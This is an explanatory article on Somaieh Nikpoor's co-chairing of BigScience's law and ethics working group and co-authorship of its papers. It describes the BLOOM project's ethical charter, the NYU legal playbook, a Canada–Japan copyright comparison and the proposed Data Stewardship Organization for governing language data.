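# Somaieh Nikpoor's role in the BigScience workshop and the BLOOM model

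## Who Somaieh Nikpoor is and what the record shows of the role

Somaieh Nikpoor is an economist and data scientist who has held data and artificial intelligence posts in several Canadian federal departments. Nikpoor also co-chaired the law and ethics working group of BigScience, an open research workshop that ran in 2021 and 2022 and built the large language model BLOOM. More than a thousand people joined the workshop, and almost everything it produced was collective work, so the evidence for Nikpoor's part is mostly membership lists, author lists and short notes on who contributed what.

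### Language models and the BigScience workshop

A large language model is a computer program that predicts text. Given the start of a passage, it estimates how likely each possible next word is. It can write by picking a word and repeating the step. *Release of largest trained open-science multilingual language model ever*, the announcement of BLOOM by the French national research centre (CNRS), compares this to a predictive keyboard. *BLOOM* (Le Scao, Fan and colleagues, 2022), the main paper on the model, gives the formal definition. Text consists of tokens, which may be words, parts of words or single characters, and the probability of a passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given all the tokens before it. For three tokens a, b and c, that is p(a) × p(b | a) × p(c | a, b).

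The model gets these probabilities from its training text. BLOOM's was ROOTS, a 1.6-terabyte collection of text in 46 human languages and 13 programming languages. During training, a computer repeatedly compares the model's predictions with the words that actually come next and adjusts the numbers inside the model to improve the predictions. These numbers are called weights, or parameters, and BLOOM has 176 billion of them. Anyone who has the weights and a big enough computer can run the model. Both the training text and the weights raise legal questions, because people hold rights in the text and whoever releases the weights has to decide what others may do with them.

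Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, started BigScience in January 2021 with two French public bodies, GENCI and IDRIS. GENCI grants researchers time on national supercomputers, and the IDRIS computing centre runs one of them, Jean Zay. *Social Context of LLMs* (Jernite, Ilić and colleagues, 2022) gives the organisers' reasons. Training large models had become so expensive that large private laboratories did most of it and seldom shared complete details, so regulators and the public could only respond to harms after the fact. Le Scao and colleagues add that most large models learned mainly from English text. They also name EleutherAI, a grassroots research collective, as the only non-corporate developer of such models outside China before BigScience.

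BigScience was meant as an open alternative, run on a public machine, with people from law, philosophy, anthropology and linguistics working alongside the engineers. Training on that machine, Jean Zay, took three and a half months. GENCI announced the result on 12 July 2022 in *Delivery of the largest "open science" multilingual language model ever produced*.

Sources disagree on the size of the workshop. The organisers used the most common figure, over 1,000 participants from 60 countries, as did Jernite, Rogers and colleagues (2022) in *Data Governance in the Age of Large-Scale Data-Driven Language Technology*, the workshop's proposal for governing language data. Laurençon, Saulnier and colleagues, in *The BigScience ROOTS Corpus*, add that the participants came from more than 250 institutions. But Le Scao and colleagues count over 1,200 registered people and 38 countries, and NYU Law's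 *NYU Legal Hackathon 2026 Data and Society Hugging Face* (2026) gives more than 40 countries. The ethical charter that BigScience drafted before the model existed gives over 900 researchers from 50 countries. None of these sources explains the differences. The starting date also varies. Laurençon and colleagues put it in May 2021, which may be when the one-year programme opened after some months of preparation.

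The headline number of participants also covers very different levels of effort. Everyone who joined was an "advisor" by default, a role that involved reading a newsletter every two weeks and offering feedback. Le Scao and colleagues report that hundreds of people contributed directly to something the workshop released. They worked in about 30 working groups, on topics from the model's architecture to its carbon footprint, and the organisers encouraged them to join more than one. Nikpoor was one of about 60 people who chaired a group.

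### Career and affiliations

Nikpoor received a doctorate in economics from the University of Ottawa in 2017. The thesis was *Three Essays on Modeling Aging Population*, according to the Mathematics Genealogy Project's *Somaieh Nikpoor*. Iasa Global's short biography, *Somaieh Nikpoor*, dates from Nikpoor's time as a research advisor at Employment and Social Development Canada, where Nikpoor experimented with machine learning models to see whether they could improve service delivery. Before that, Nikpoor was a data scientist in the federal immigration department's Advanced Analytics Lab.

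By October 2024 Nikpoor was lead for data science and AI strategy at Transport Canada, according to Singapore Technology Week's *Dr. Somaieh Nikpoor*, a speaker's biography. The work included planning how the department should adopt AI and analytics, and supporting policy on both. Nikpoor was by then also an adjunct professor in the Technology Innovation Management programme at Carleton University's business school. Carleton's *Somaieh Nikpoor* confirms the post but gives no start date. None of these biographies mentions legal training.

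It is uncertain which of these jobs Nikpoor held during BigScience. The order is fairly clear, with immigration first, then employment, then transport. That makes the employment department the most likely employer in 2021 and 2022, but the Iasa Global biography is undated, and the move to Transport Canada could have happened at any time before October 2024.

According to the same biography, Nikpoor was running an AI ethics stream with Aggregate Intellect, an AI company, while at the employment department. Ian Yu, who co-wrote the ROOTS paper with Nikpoor, listed Aggregate Intellect as an affiliation on it. It is plausible that Nikpoor came to BigScience through contacts there, but nothing documents this.

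The BigScience governance paper and the ROOTS paper both list Nikpoor's affiliation as the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), a non-profit organisation, rather than a government department. This is some evidence that the work was separate from Nikpoor's government job, but it does not show whether a department knew of the work, approved it or used it. It would be wrong to describe Nikpoor as Canada's representative in the workshop.

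Nikpoor's own account might settle such points, but no talk, interview or post in which Nikpoor describes the BigScience work, or connects it with public service, has come to light. The closest in subject is the talk on ethical AI strategies and governance in the Canadian public sector that accompanied the Singapore biography. The biography mentions collaborations with universities and non-profits, but not BigScience.

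### The working-group roster

The main evidence that Nikpoor was a chair is a shared online document in which BigScience listed its groups, members and chairs. BigScience listed four chairs for the Legal and Ethical Scholarship group: Carlos Muñoz Ferrandis, Giada Pistilli, Somaieh Nikpoor and David Lansky. The group had around 60 members and belonged to the part of the workshop that was creating the dataset. Its task was to discuss legal topics and pass the results to the larger data governance group.

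Nikpoor is also listed as a member of the privacy group, which studied the technology, policy, ethics and law of protecting personal information and was responsible for removing such information from the final training data. Five other people chaired the group. Nikpoor is not listed as a member of the main data governance group.

That absence is probably not significant, even though Nikpoor co-wrote the paper that presents the governance group's findings. Peter Henderson, Aaron Gokaslan and Jörg Frohberg also co-wrote it, and they too are on the law and ethics list but not the governance list. People evidently worked across groups without signing up to each one, as one would expect when one group's task was to supply another.

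A chair's duties were mostly organisational. Chairs coordinated the group's work, organised how it made decisions, wrote regular summaries for the rest of the workshop and attended meetings of all the chairs. They maintained the material that helped newcomers join, and they had to keep discussion respectful and see that people followed the code of conduct. If nobody else in a group was active, its chairs had to produce a bare-bones version of the task themselves. In a group with 60 listed members and four chairs, coordination probably mattered more than this fallback duty, although many of those listed may not have been active.

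Most chairs put themselves forward. Existing chairs had a say over additional ones, and the organising group voted when a decision was needed. The organisers, "Thomas Wolf in particular" (a co-founder of Hugging Face), could also ask a chair to step down if the person's involvement fell short of what the role required. The rules included a warning to expect "a certain degree of arbitrariness". Because the organisers could ask chairs to step down, the title is better evidence of real involvement than a name on an open sign-up sheet would be. It doesn't show how strictly the organisers applied the rule, and the roster has no record of hours or individual tasks.

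The roster is also subject to change, and a note in its table of contents describes the chairs as "evolving". It is inconsistent in places. For example, the table of contents lists three chairs for data governance, while the group's own entry lists two. For the law and ethics group, both list the same four names, so Nikpoor's chairmanship is not in doubt. But the document doesn't show when Nikpoor took the role, whether all four served for the same period, or whether someone else had chaired the group earlier.

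### The authorship record

Three papers from the workshop have Nikpoor as an author, and they differ a good deal in how much they reveal.

The governance paper, presented in June 2022 at FAccT, an academic conference on fairness, accountability and transparency, has the shortest author list, at 21 names. Nikpoor is sixteenth. With a list this short, it is reasonable to treat Nikpoor as one of the people behind the proposal, but a place in the middle of the list does not show which passages or ideas Nikpoor contributed.

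The ROOTS paper lists Nikpoor among its 54 authors and includes an appendix of individual contributions. Nikpoor's entry reads, in part, "co-led the development of ethical/legal charter", and also lists a contribution to the paper's section on ethical considerations. This is the most specific credit in the record, and it is especially useful because the charter itself has no named authors. Many other entries mention loading, cleaning or filtering text, but Nikpoor's does not, which suggests that Nikpoor's work on the dataset did not include those tasks.

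The BLOOM paper credits several hundred people under headings for the kind of work they did. Nikpoor is listed under two, "Dataset" and "Broader Impacts". Le Scao and colleagues define the headings broadly at the end of the paper. "Dataset" covers people who worked on finding, organising and processing the data, and it automatically includes everyone who co-wrote the governance paper or the ROOTS paper. Co-authorship was enough to qualify Nikpoor, so the "Dataset" listing is not evidence of any other work on the data.

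"Broader Impacts" covers people who wrote the ethical charter, the licence or the model card, which describes the model and its limits. It also covers people who studied privacy, social impacts or BLOOM's carbon footprint. Nikpoor's work on the charter would explain the listing, and so might membership of the privacy group. The heading alone does not show that Nikpoor helped to write the licence.

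A listing of this kind generally shows that the people who put the paper together counted Nikpoor as a contributor. It does not show how much Nikpoor contributed, or make each author responsible for the whole of BLOOM. The journal version, BigScience Workshop's *BLOOM* (2024), goes further in treating the work as collective, naming the workshop as the only author on its title page.

The 2022 paper has one heading that separates people by how involved they were. "Major Contributors" lists 35 people without whom BLOOM would not have happened, or who spent more than 20 per cent of their time on BigScience. The list does not include Nikpoor or the other three chairs of the law and ethics group, Muñoz Ferrandis, Pistilli and Lansky. It therefore sets the chairs apart from the core of the project but does not distinguish Nikpoor from the other three. Pistilli, an ethicist at Hugging Face, is the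 only one of the four also listed under "Organization", the heading for people who coordinated the workshop as a whole.

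## How the law and ethics group worked

Legal questions came up in all of BigScience's working groups. The law and ethics group collected these questions, researched them and passed the answers to the people writing the project's rules. The fullest description of this process is the second article in a series on the workshop by Jernite and colleagues. It is an inside account, since two of the three co-authors, Pistilli and Muñoz Ferrandis, chaired the group with Nikpoor.

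In the first article in the series, Jernite and colleagues explain how the organisers divided the work into ethics, law and governance. They treat ethics as voluntary, law as enforced by penalties, and governance as the procedures that put both into practice. The group accordingly produced two main documents, an ethical charter for the whole project and a guide to the law called the legal playbook. BigScience intended the charter to inform more specific documents, including the rules for data and BLOOM's licence.

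The legal research had two purposes. The organisers wanted volunteers to be able to take part without risking penalties in their own countries. They also treated each country's laws as evidence of what people there value.

### The ethical charter

Work on the charter began with a shared document in which participants suggested values. They then held discussions every two weeks for months. In *BigScience*, a 2022 retrospective by seven participants, Akiki, Pistilli and colleagues write that live meetings alternated with written comments, partly because arguments about values stirred up emotions. More people joined in once there was a first draft to react to. Experts in applied ethics and law then revised the text. The ROOTS paper credits Nikpoor with co-leading this work.

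BigScience adopted the latest version of the charter through a questionnaire, which reached people who had no time for the meetings but left less room for nuance. Akiki and colleagues do not give the number of replies, so it is hard to judge how widely participants supported the charter. Any member who disagreed with a value had the right to object, and BigScience planned to update the text when necessary.

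The charter has five core values:

| Value | What BigScience meant by it | Main means of achieving it |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusivity | Equal access without discrimination, and a sense of belonging | Bringing disciplines together |
| Diversity | Participants from many countries, fields and kinds of institution | Building a multilingual system |
| Reproducibility | Other researchers can repeat the experiments and check the conclusions | Publicising the work and sharing its progress |
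| Openness | Researchers can join the project, and its results are available to them | Explaining the results to people outside science |
| Responsibility | Contributors answer for social and environmental effects, individually and together | No separate means |

The five values are intrinsic, or worth having for their own sake. The means in the last column are extrinsic values, which matter because they help to achieve something else. BigScience made this distinction so that participants could replace a means that stopped working while keeping the core values the same. *Stronger Together* (Pistilli, Jernite and colleagues, 2023) illustrates it with transparency. A company that openly admits to collecting all its users' personal data is transparent, but that doesn't make the practice good. The sorting is debatable, though. Many scientists would say that reproducibility matters because it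 helps them catch errors, which would make it a means too.

Jernite and colleagues also needed an approach for cases where values conflict. The best-known Western theories are utilitarianism, which judges actions by their effect on overall well-being, deontology, which judges them by duties, and virtue ethics, which looks at character. Jernite and colleagues considered all three a poor fit because, in their view, each works towards a single definition of values. They wanted people from different cultures and disciplines to keep their own, so they chose the Confucian idea of harmony, in which different parties coexist and the right balance between them depends on the situation.

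This is a rough account of Western ethics. Value pluralism, the view that there are several basic values rather than one, has Western defenders too, and the charter's definitions of intrinsic and extrinsic value come from a chapter on the subject by the philosopher Chris Heathwood. Harmony also doesn't rank the values. If openness is a reason to release a model to everyone and responsibility is a reason to hold it back, people who accept the ideal of harmony still have to work out a balance. For BLOOM, the result was open release under a licence that forbids certain uses.

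The charter had little force by itself. Pistilli and colleagues class such documents as soft law, which is not straightforward to enforce, and argue that they need a licence and technical documentation to support them. They give the example of reproducibility, where a licence can give people the right to reuse and study a model, and its model card can list the hardware needed to repeat the training. The example shows that the documents fit together, but it is weaker evidence that the charter changed any decision, especially as Pistilli and Muñoz Ferrandis had worked on the documents.

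### Decisions by consensus

BigScience aimed for consensus rather than unanimity. Participants continued discussing a decision until they had dealt with all major objections, but someone who preferred another option could still let it go ahead. According to Akiki and colleagues, participants had to address the concerns of people whom the decision directly affected or who had relevant expertise.

Decisions that involved several groups, such as the project's timeline, were sometimes difficult. Chairs and other available members discussed them in video calls, on Slack and in comments on documents, which also left a record of disagreements. They usually reached consensus, but in a few cases they gave up and asked another core organiser to "make a call".

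Deadlines put more strain on the system, because the supercomputer was available only for a limited time. Hugging Face often solved the problem by assigning its own resources, and Akiki and colleagues doubt that the project would have achieved as much without those resources. The company therefore probably had more influence than one would expect from the consensus rule alone. Live meetings also made influence unequal, because they were the best way to convey nuance but were hard to schedule for people on every continent.

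### The legal hackathon

In January 2022, students at New York University's law school took on the questions that had built up over the previous months. BigScience reports on its event page that more than 30 students spent the first week of the month on legal research, through the school's pro bono programme for public interest organisations. The Allen Institute for AI (AI2), a non-profit research institute, was a partner.

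The students were taking a master of laws. Most were already qualified lawyers in their home countries, and many had extensive experience in companies or public interest work. They gave BigScience expertise on several legal systems that a volunteer project could hardly have paid for. Neither BigScience's page nor the article by Jernite and colleagues mentions Nikpoor in connection with the event.

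The students drafted hundreds of pages, including the playbook. According to Hugging Face's *AI Legal Hackathons*, an online collection of the results, the playbook came out in March 2022 after a review. BLOOM's training took three and a half months and ended shortly before the model's release in July, so it must have started at about the time the playbook appeared. Le Scao and colleagues report that research on the law outside the United States guided the project's choices throughout. The finished playbook came too late to guide choices about the training text, so the research behind those choices must have been the students' drafts or earlier work.

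### The legal playbook

The playbook is a guide for researchers who work with language data. Its makers particularly wanted to help people without access to lawyers, including researchers in communities whose languages get little attention. It covers five themes:

- Intellectual property: which content the law protects, and whether rights in a text carry over to a dataset or a model trained on it.
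- Licensing: what licences are available for AI systems, and how they interact with websites' terms of use and with the law.
- Research exceptions: whether researchers may use protected material more freely than others.
- Privacy: what concerns different kinds of web content raise, and what researchers' responsibilities are.
- Regulated content: whether the law forbids or restricts collecting, storing or training on certain material.

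Sources differ on the number of jurisdictions. Jernite and colleagues give nine for the hackathon. But the OECD's catalogue entry, *Legal Playbook for Natural Language Processing Researchers (BigScience)*, which appears to use the makers' own description, lists ten: France, Belgium, Switzerland, Brazil, Colombia, Canada, China, South Korea, Japan and South Africa. The makers may have added one during the review. The United States is not on the list, which fits Le Scao and colleagues' description of the research.

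The choice of countries was useful because the law varies widely between countries. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2024), a think tank, text and data mining (the computer analysis of large collections of material) is legal for research in most rich countries but legally risky in Latin America. The playbook includes Brazil and Colombia.

### One question in two countries

The playbook's themes suggest three questions for a researcher who wants to copy copyrighted web pages to train a language model: whether the text is protected, whether a contract or licence restricts its use, and whether the law makes an exception for research. Statutes and published commentary are enough to try applying these questions to Canada and Japan.

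In Canada, copyright protects most web pages, even if they are free to read, but it does not protect bare facts. A contract can also restrict copying that copyright law allows. The Canadian Federation of Library Associations' *Statement on Text and Data Mining Research* (2025) describes a Canadian-led group that had to retract an accepted paper on vaccine hesitancy and COVID-19. The federation believes the law would have allowed the study, but the researchers had no licence to mine the news database they used, and its contract overrode their legal rights.

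If no contract prevents the copying, the researcher needs a copyright exception, which in Canada is fair dealing. The copying must be fair and for a purpose listed in the Copyright Act, such as research. To judge fairness, courts consider, among other things, how much someone copied, what alternatives there were and how the copying affects the original work. Training involves copying whole works in bulk, so the amount counts against it. The University of New Brunswick's library advises in its *Frequently Asked Questions* that Canadian courts have not given researchers enough direction to rely on fair dealing for this, and it recommends asking for permission.

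The effect on the original work also matters. Brown, Byl and Grossman (2021) argue in *Are machine learning corpora “fair dealing” under Canadian law?* that Canadian law may forbid training when the system's output competes with the works it learned from. This argument could apply to BLOOM, which can write new text. The Carnegie Endowment lists Canada among the countries where text mining for research is legal, but that is a general claim, and training a model that generates text is a harder case. The copying may be lawful in Canada, but a careful researcher could not count on it.

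Japanese law is much clearer. Article 30-4 of the Copyright Act, added in 2018, allows companies as well as universities to use works for data analysis when the purpose is not to enjoy the ideas or feelings expressed in them. The main limit is that the use must not unreasonably harm the copyright owner's interests. So the researcher can usually go ahead in Japan, but the same plan would be legally uncertain in Canada.

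BigScience's volunteers lived in dozens of countries, its text came from all over the world and its computer was in France. A project like this also has to work out which country's law applies to each act of copying. The legal answer does not settle the ethical question. Pistilli and colleagues point out that collecting artists' images without consent could be lawful and still seem wrong to the artists.

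The answers also go out of date. The playbook is described as research on the law at around the time of its last update, not as legal advice. One of its questions is what fair use means in American law and whether other countries have anything similar. The Canadian Association of Research Libraries' *Digest 2 Legal Frameworks* (2025) reports that a US court ruled in 2025 that training on legally obtained material was fair use. An answer from March 2022 predates that important decision.

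The ruling does not settle the matter even in the United States. According to the University of British Columbia's UBC Wiki, other courts disagree, and training on pirated copies is still risky. American decisions don't bind Canadian judges either, although a Canadian court might find the reasoning persuasive. A researcher in Canada would now do better to start with a newer guide, such as the law firm Osler's *AI in Canada* (2025), which has a chapter on copyright.

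### Difficulties of working across disciplines

Akiki and colleagues surveyed participants at the end of the project. Respondents rated communication within their working groups very highly, but communication between groups much lower. This was a particular problem for the law and ethics group, which depended on other groups for its questions and had to get its answers back to them. Most respondents were computer scientists, and most said they worked mainly with other computer scientists. Only 24 of the more than 1,200 people who had registered answered, so the survey is weak evidence about the workshop as a whole. People who had lost touch with the project were probably less likely to reply.

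Ideally, BigScience would have worked out its rules for data first, then looked for sources, then prepared and analysed the text. Limited time on the supercomputer forced the groups to do much of this at once, with mixed success. Akiki and colleagues add that planning became harder as the project took on more connected questions. They still defend the broad approach, arguing that a much smaller team could have trained a multilingual model but would not have met the project's goals of responsibility and inclusivity.

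BigScience also had no legal entity of its own. This made it easier for people to join without formal approval from their employers, but it put off companies whose legal departments had a strong say in what employees did. BigScience could not pay contributors or cover expenses such as licensing fees, so legal and ethical work depended on volunteers who did it alongside their jobs. In the survey, participants asked for more steering and more funding, and some criticised the dominance of English. Almost 70 per cent said they would join a follow-up project.

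### Later hackathons

The partnership with New York University continued after BLOOM's release. The second hackathon, in March 2023, was about the wording of responsible AI licences and the rights of people whose data goes into training. BigScience (2023) planned for about 50 hours of research per student. The results included a memo on how regulators in the United States, the European Union and Canada respond to concerns about AI.

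For the 2024 edition, BigScience (2024) asked students to help people find the laws and authorities they could turn to when an AI system caused harm. This was a change from the playbook, which mainly helped researchers stay within the law.

The partner for a later edition was Data & Society, a non-profit that studies the social effects of technology. BigScience's call for students included projects on the legal tools that communities can use to challenge or control data centres, how workers can oppose inappropriate AI tools in their workplaces, and how the industrial strategies of the United States and China compare.

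## The proposal for governing language data

Researchers could use the playbook to look up the law, but it did not settle who should keep the text for BLOOM, who else could use it, or how people could have their own words removed. In the governance paper, which Nikpoor co-wrote, Jernite and colleagues address these questions by proposing an international network of institutions that hold and share language data, coordinated by a Data Stewardship Organization.

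### Why existing repositories were not enough

Large models need far more text than earlier ones did. BERT, a Google model from 2018, learned from 3.3 billion words, while DeepMind's Chinchilla, from 2022, learned from over 1.4 trillion tokens. Text on that scale has authors, owners and subjects in many countries, especially if it is multilingual. Jernite and colleagues reviewed the ways researchers already shared text and found that most gave these people little say.

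Some datasets come from central bodies such as the Linguistic Data Consortium. These datasets stay the same, so researchers all get the same version and can compare their results fairly. But the central body alone decides how to share the data, and the people described in it usually can't see or challenge those decisions.

Anyone can upload a dataset to a public repository such as the one run by Hugging Face. Uploaders must work out for themselves whether they have the legal right to do so, often without the necessary expertise, and the rules are hard to enforce. Jernite and colleagues conclude that such repositories can hardly guarantee consent or contestation (a rights-holder's challenge to the use of their data). The conclusion is frank, since Jernite and two of the co-authors worked for Hugging Face.

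Other projects recreate datasets that their owners have kept private or withdrawn, such as BookCorpus, a collection of books. *The ROOTS Search Tool* (Piktus, Akiki and colleagues, 2023) reports that BookCorpus's creators gathered the books without the writers' permission and eventually took the collection down. By 2022 other people had made at least two replacements, so similar collections were still available.

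The closest existing model was Wikimedia, the network of projects that includes Wikipedia. Its volunteer editors maintain the content, write and revise their own rules, and build many of the tools they need. The Wikimedia Foundation supports them, much as the Data Stewardship Organization would support its members. But Wikimedia's open licences limit contributors' control over how others use their work, and some Indigenous communities worry that outsiders will exploit the knowledge they share. The proposal would let communities take part on more restrictive terms.

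### The eight values

Jernite and colleagues base their proposal on eight values. They connect most of them with one of three families of legal rights:

| Value | Meaning | Related rights |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion, representation and non-discrimination | Equal access to cultural resources and language technology | User rights |
| Autonomy, consent and contestation | People and communities control whether public resources include their language data | Privacy and property |
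| Privacy | People control who can see information that identifies them | Privacy |
| Just rewards | People and communities share in the benefits of using their language and data | Property |
| Licensing and attribution | People have legal control over their data and work | Property |
| Local knowledge | Local views of the values come first in local decisions | None given |
| Participation | The values change with the needs and feedback of those involved | None given |
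| Beneficence | All the other values are subject to "do no harm" | None given |

The governance group's three co-leads wrote most of its planning documents. One of them later read these in date order and marked the values that people had stated or seemed to take for granted. About ten members then discussed the marked passages and wrote definitions of the values, usually before naming them. They had a basic list of values within two months. The group later grew to more than 50 people, and new members learned about the values when they joined.

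BigScience's early web page *Data Governance* lists only five values, omitting local knowledge, participation and just rewards. The value of just rewards reflects a concern raised by participants, especially those with ties to Africa and South-East Asia, that outsiders could exploit fully open data without sharing the benefits.

The other two additions came from doubts about the list's sources. The participants represented only a small part of the world's cultures, so values taken from their documents could favour their own interests. Jernite and colleagues therefore compared the list with human rights texts. They found support for non-discrimination in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, for privacy in the UN covenant on civil and political rights, and for just rewards in the covenant on economic, social and cultural rights.

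Jernite and colleagues didn't want to rely on human rights documents alone either. There are many of these documents, with different philosophical foundations, and some scholars question whether their idea of the "human" is universal. Human rights law has also focused on the relationship between individuals and the state, while language data involves companies and communities too. In response, they added local knowledge and participation, so that people elsewhere could interpret the values and help change them.

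This is a sensible answer, but it works only if outsiders have real power to change the list, and the proposal leaves open how they would do so. The paper cites researchers who warn that people who write standards first tend to protect their own interests, and about ten people wrote the first version of this one.

### Property, privacy and user rights

Property rights let people control and profit from what they create. American lawyers often compare them to a bundle of sticks because they consist of separate rights, such as the right to payment and the right to credit. A newspaper could use them to allow research on its articles but refuse commercial use. The rights are limited, since copyright expires and many countries have exceptions for research.

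Privacy rights can restrict the use of a text even when it is public and nobody claims to own it. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), researchers may need consent for a specific purpose, and people can withdraw that consent or ask for records about them to be corrected or deleted. Removing names often doesn't make a text anonymous, because most longer passages are unique. Anyone can find who wrote a tweet by searching for its wording.

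User rights belong to people who use language technology or are affected by it, even if none of their text is in the training data. In the United States, for example, the National Association of the Deaf argued that some automatic captions were so poor that they violated deaf people's right to accessible services. Anti-discrimination laws may also require developers to ensure that their systems treat different groups fairly.

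These rights can conflict. Privacy and property rights are usually reasons to leave text out of the training data, but a model may work badly for people whose language is scarce in that data, which is a reason to include more text in their language. Jernite and colleagues hope to reduce this conflict by giving marginalised groups more control over how the data represents them. Some groups might still prefer to keep their text out, and the model would then probably work less well for them.

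### The six actors

The proposal divides the work among six kinds of actor:

- **Rights-holders** have privacy or property rights in the data and decide whether to share it.
- **Data providers**, such as newspapers and archives, bring data into the network. They may also be rights-holders.
- **Data hosts** store the data, prepare it for use and control access to it.
- **Data modelers** use the data for research or to build language technology.
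- **Data helpers** include lawyers from each region and advocacy groups for people affected by the technology.
- **The Data Stewardship Organization** brings together representatives of all the others and supplies standard documents and shared tools.

One institution can have several roles. BigScience's early web page gives a national library as an example of both a provider and a host. Hosts would serve their data for at least a year. BigScience was looking for partners in the United States, Japan, Kenya, France and Vietnam.

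Jernite and colleagues wanted hosts to be close to their providers, preferably in the same country. A local host is more likely to understand which uses a provider would consider acceptable, and both work under the same law. Sharing a legal system also makes removal requests simpler, since it is still unclear how far laws such as the GDPR apply abroad.

### The agreements between them

The network relies on two binding agreements. In the agreement between provider and host, the provider sets conditions for the use and distribution of the data and can ask for something in return, such as a cleaned-up version of the data. The agreement between host and modeler repeats the provider's restrictions and adds any that the host wants. Jernite and colleagues call this "contractual flow-down". For instance, if a newspaper allows only non-commercial research, every laboratory that gets its articles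 from the host has to accept the same limit.

Modelers must also agree not to redistribute the data, and they may have to fetch a fresh copy after a fixed period. Otherwise, text that a host has deleted could remain in old copies indefinitely.

Providers can write their own licences, which matters to communities that mainstream law serves badly. Jernite and colleagues give the example of a Māori data sovereignty licence. But a host that combines data from many providers has to reconcile many sets of conditions. A single standard licence would be much easier to manage and would help providers who can't afford a lawyer.

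The proposal is meant to combine the benefits of both. The Data Stewardship Organization offers a standard licence to anyone who wants one and sorts other licences into categories, with rules for combining them. This should work when one licence is simply stricter than another. But if two licences contradict each other, for example because one requires open release of any resulting model and the other forbids it, the host would have to leave out one of the sources.

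An appendix to the paper contains a template for the agreement between provider and host, but not for the one between host and modeler. Providers can choose how widely to share their data, from use by the host alone to public release. Public release removes much of the protection because anyone can then copy the text.

The template, labelled version 0.1, needed more work. It describes the provider's licence as irrevocable, but another clause lets either side end the agreement with 60 days' notice. It also refers to a clause on governing law that isn't there, a serious gap in a contract for use across borders. Neither side may charge fees or royalties, which fits awkwardly with the value of just rewards. Jernite and colleagues acknowledge that writing agreements to satisfy the law in every region involved was among their hardest problems.

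The paper credits the template to "legal scholars and others interested" and has no statement of individual contributions. As a chair of the law and ethics group, Nikpoor may well have worked on the template, but there is no direct evidence of it.

### Illustration: a request for removal

In an invented example of the procedure, a radio station supplies transcripts of its programmes to its country's national library, which acts as the host. In one programme, a presenter discusses a local shopkeeper's bankruptcy. A laboratory abroad gets the transcripts from the library and trains a language model on them. The shopkeeper then asks to have the passage removed.

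1. The shopkeeper has to discover that the passage is in the collection. An early draft of the values included relatively easy ways for people to check this.
2. The shopkeeper sends a request to the library. Under the template, the library would probably have to tell the station about the claim and stop using the data until they resolve it.
3. The library decides whether the request is legitimate under local law and norms. It may have to weigh the shopkeeper's privacy against the public interest in the story. If it has no procedure of its own, it can use the standard one from the Data Stewardship Organization.
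4. If the library accepts the request, it deletes the passage from its collection. The recording in the station's own archive is a separate matter.
5. The laboratory still has its old copy. The paper doesn't fix a period for renewing copies, but if the agreement sets it at six months, the passage could stay there for up to six months more.
6. The laboratory replaces its copy, and the models it trains on the new one learn nothing from the passage.

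The procedure does not change the laboratory's existing model, because deleting the text does not reverse the adjustments that training made to the model's weights.

It is uncertain whether the model would ever repeat the shopkeeper's story. Models are more likely to memorise text that appears many times in their training data. Piktus and colleagues found that BLOOM could complete Hamlet's "To be or not to be" speech, which appeared at least 47 times in ROOTS, but not a less famous passage from *Macbeth* that appeared at least seven times. The model would probably be even less likely to memorise a single radio transcript. But the test covered only two quotations, and newspapers might have reported the bankruptcy too.

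The laboratory could remove the passage's influence completely by retraining the model without it, but this would rarely be practical for one request, since training a model like BLOOM takes months. An option that needs less computation is "unlearning", which tries to suppress particular information in an existing model. *Nullify* (2026) presents a method that does this without changing the weights, using roughly a tenth of the computation of methods that change them. But if the laboratory had published its weights, as BigScience did, other people could run the model without the suppression.

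The law might not help much either. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) covers a copyright case that the photo agency Getty brought over the image generator Stable Diffusion. The court held that the model's weights were not "infringing copies" of the training images. The ruling would not decide the shopkeeper's privacy claim, but it suggests that owning a text does not necessarily give someone rights over a model trained on it.

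Under the template, if the station ended its agreement, the library would have to stop using the transcripts within 14 days and delete them, but this would not affect models or anything else already made from them. Jernite and colleagues knew that people could extract personal information from trained models, and they wanted data governance to reduce the risk of memorisation before training. That is the right time to act, but many people will only learn afterwards that their data was used.

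Deletion also makes experiments harder to repeat. A laboratory that tried to reproduce another's results a year later would get a slightly different collection. In the third article of their series on the workshop, Jernite and colleagues suggest publishing standard descriptions of the data and giving researchers access for specific investigations. Outsiders could then check much of the work but not repeat it exactly. The library could keep the original collection to allow exact repetition, but then it wouldn't really have deleted the passage.

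Builders of open datasets face the same conflict. In *Towards Best Practices for Open Datasets for LLM Training*, Baack, Biderman and colleagues (2025) advise them to offer a removal procedure from the start and to encourage people to use only the latest version. The paper lists the survival of older versions online as an unsolved problem. The BigScience proposal is stricter because it requires fresh copies by contract, but as a result researchers can't freely download and share the data.

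### What became of the organisation

The Data Stewardship Organization does not appear to have become a permanent body. In June 2022 Jernite and colleagues were still building it and hoped it would make the training text available after the workshop ended. In November, Le Scao and colleagues reported that BigScience had lacked the time to establish it fully before training began. BigScience instead applied parts of the proposal to ROOTS, such as agreements with some of the organisations that held the data.

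Piktus and colleagues wrote in 2023 that the workshop's governance structure had "operated only for its duration". Their search tool let people look for their own text in ROOTS and report problems, but the team intended the reports mainly for research. The reports could help get text removed if a later project used the same hosts and agreements.

The paper had some influence on later work. Baack and colleagues name it among the efforts that their guide complements, although Stella Biderman co-wrote both. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) surveys ways for communities to govern AI together and includes BigScience as an example of a shared model. Its examples of shared data governance are other schemes, such as data trusts, in which a trustee manages data for the people it concerns, and member-owned cooperatives.

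Such schemes have run into difficulties elsewhere, so a shortage of time was probably not the only obstacle for BigScience. The UK government's *Data intermediaries* (2025) describes organisations that manage data sharing as promising but held back by challenges. The digital rights network EDRi (2026) writes that existing EU data-sharing instruments "have failed to deliver uptake" and criticises a proposed reform for not identifying why. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, the reform would replace compulsory notification for data intermediaries with voluntary registration. None of these sources assesses the BigScience proposal.

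Garrido-Merchán notes that large data cooperatives struggle to monitor their members. The BigScience design would probably have a similar problem, because hosts would find it hard to check whether a laboratory abroad had deleted its old copies. According to *Terms of Care* (2026), people can't currently transfer their GDPR right to erasure to the trustee of a data trust. The BigScience design avoids this problem because rights-holders deal with the host themselves, but each person then has to find the data and make the request.

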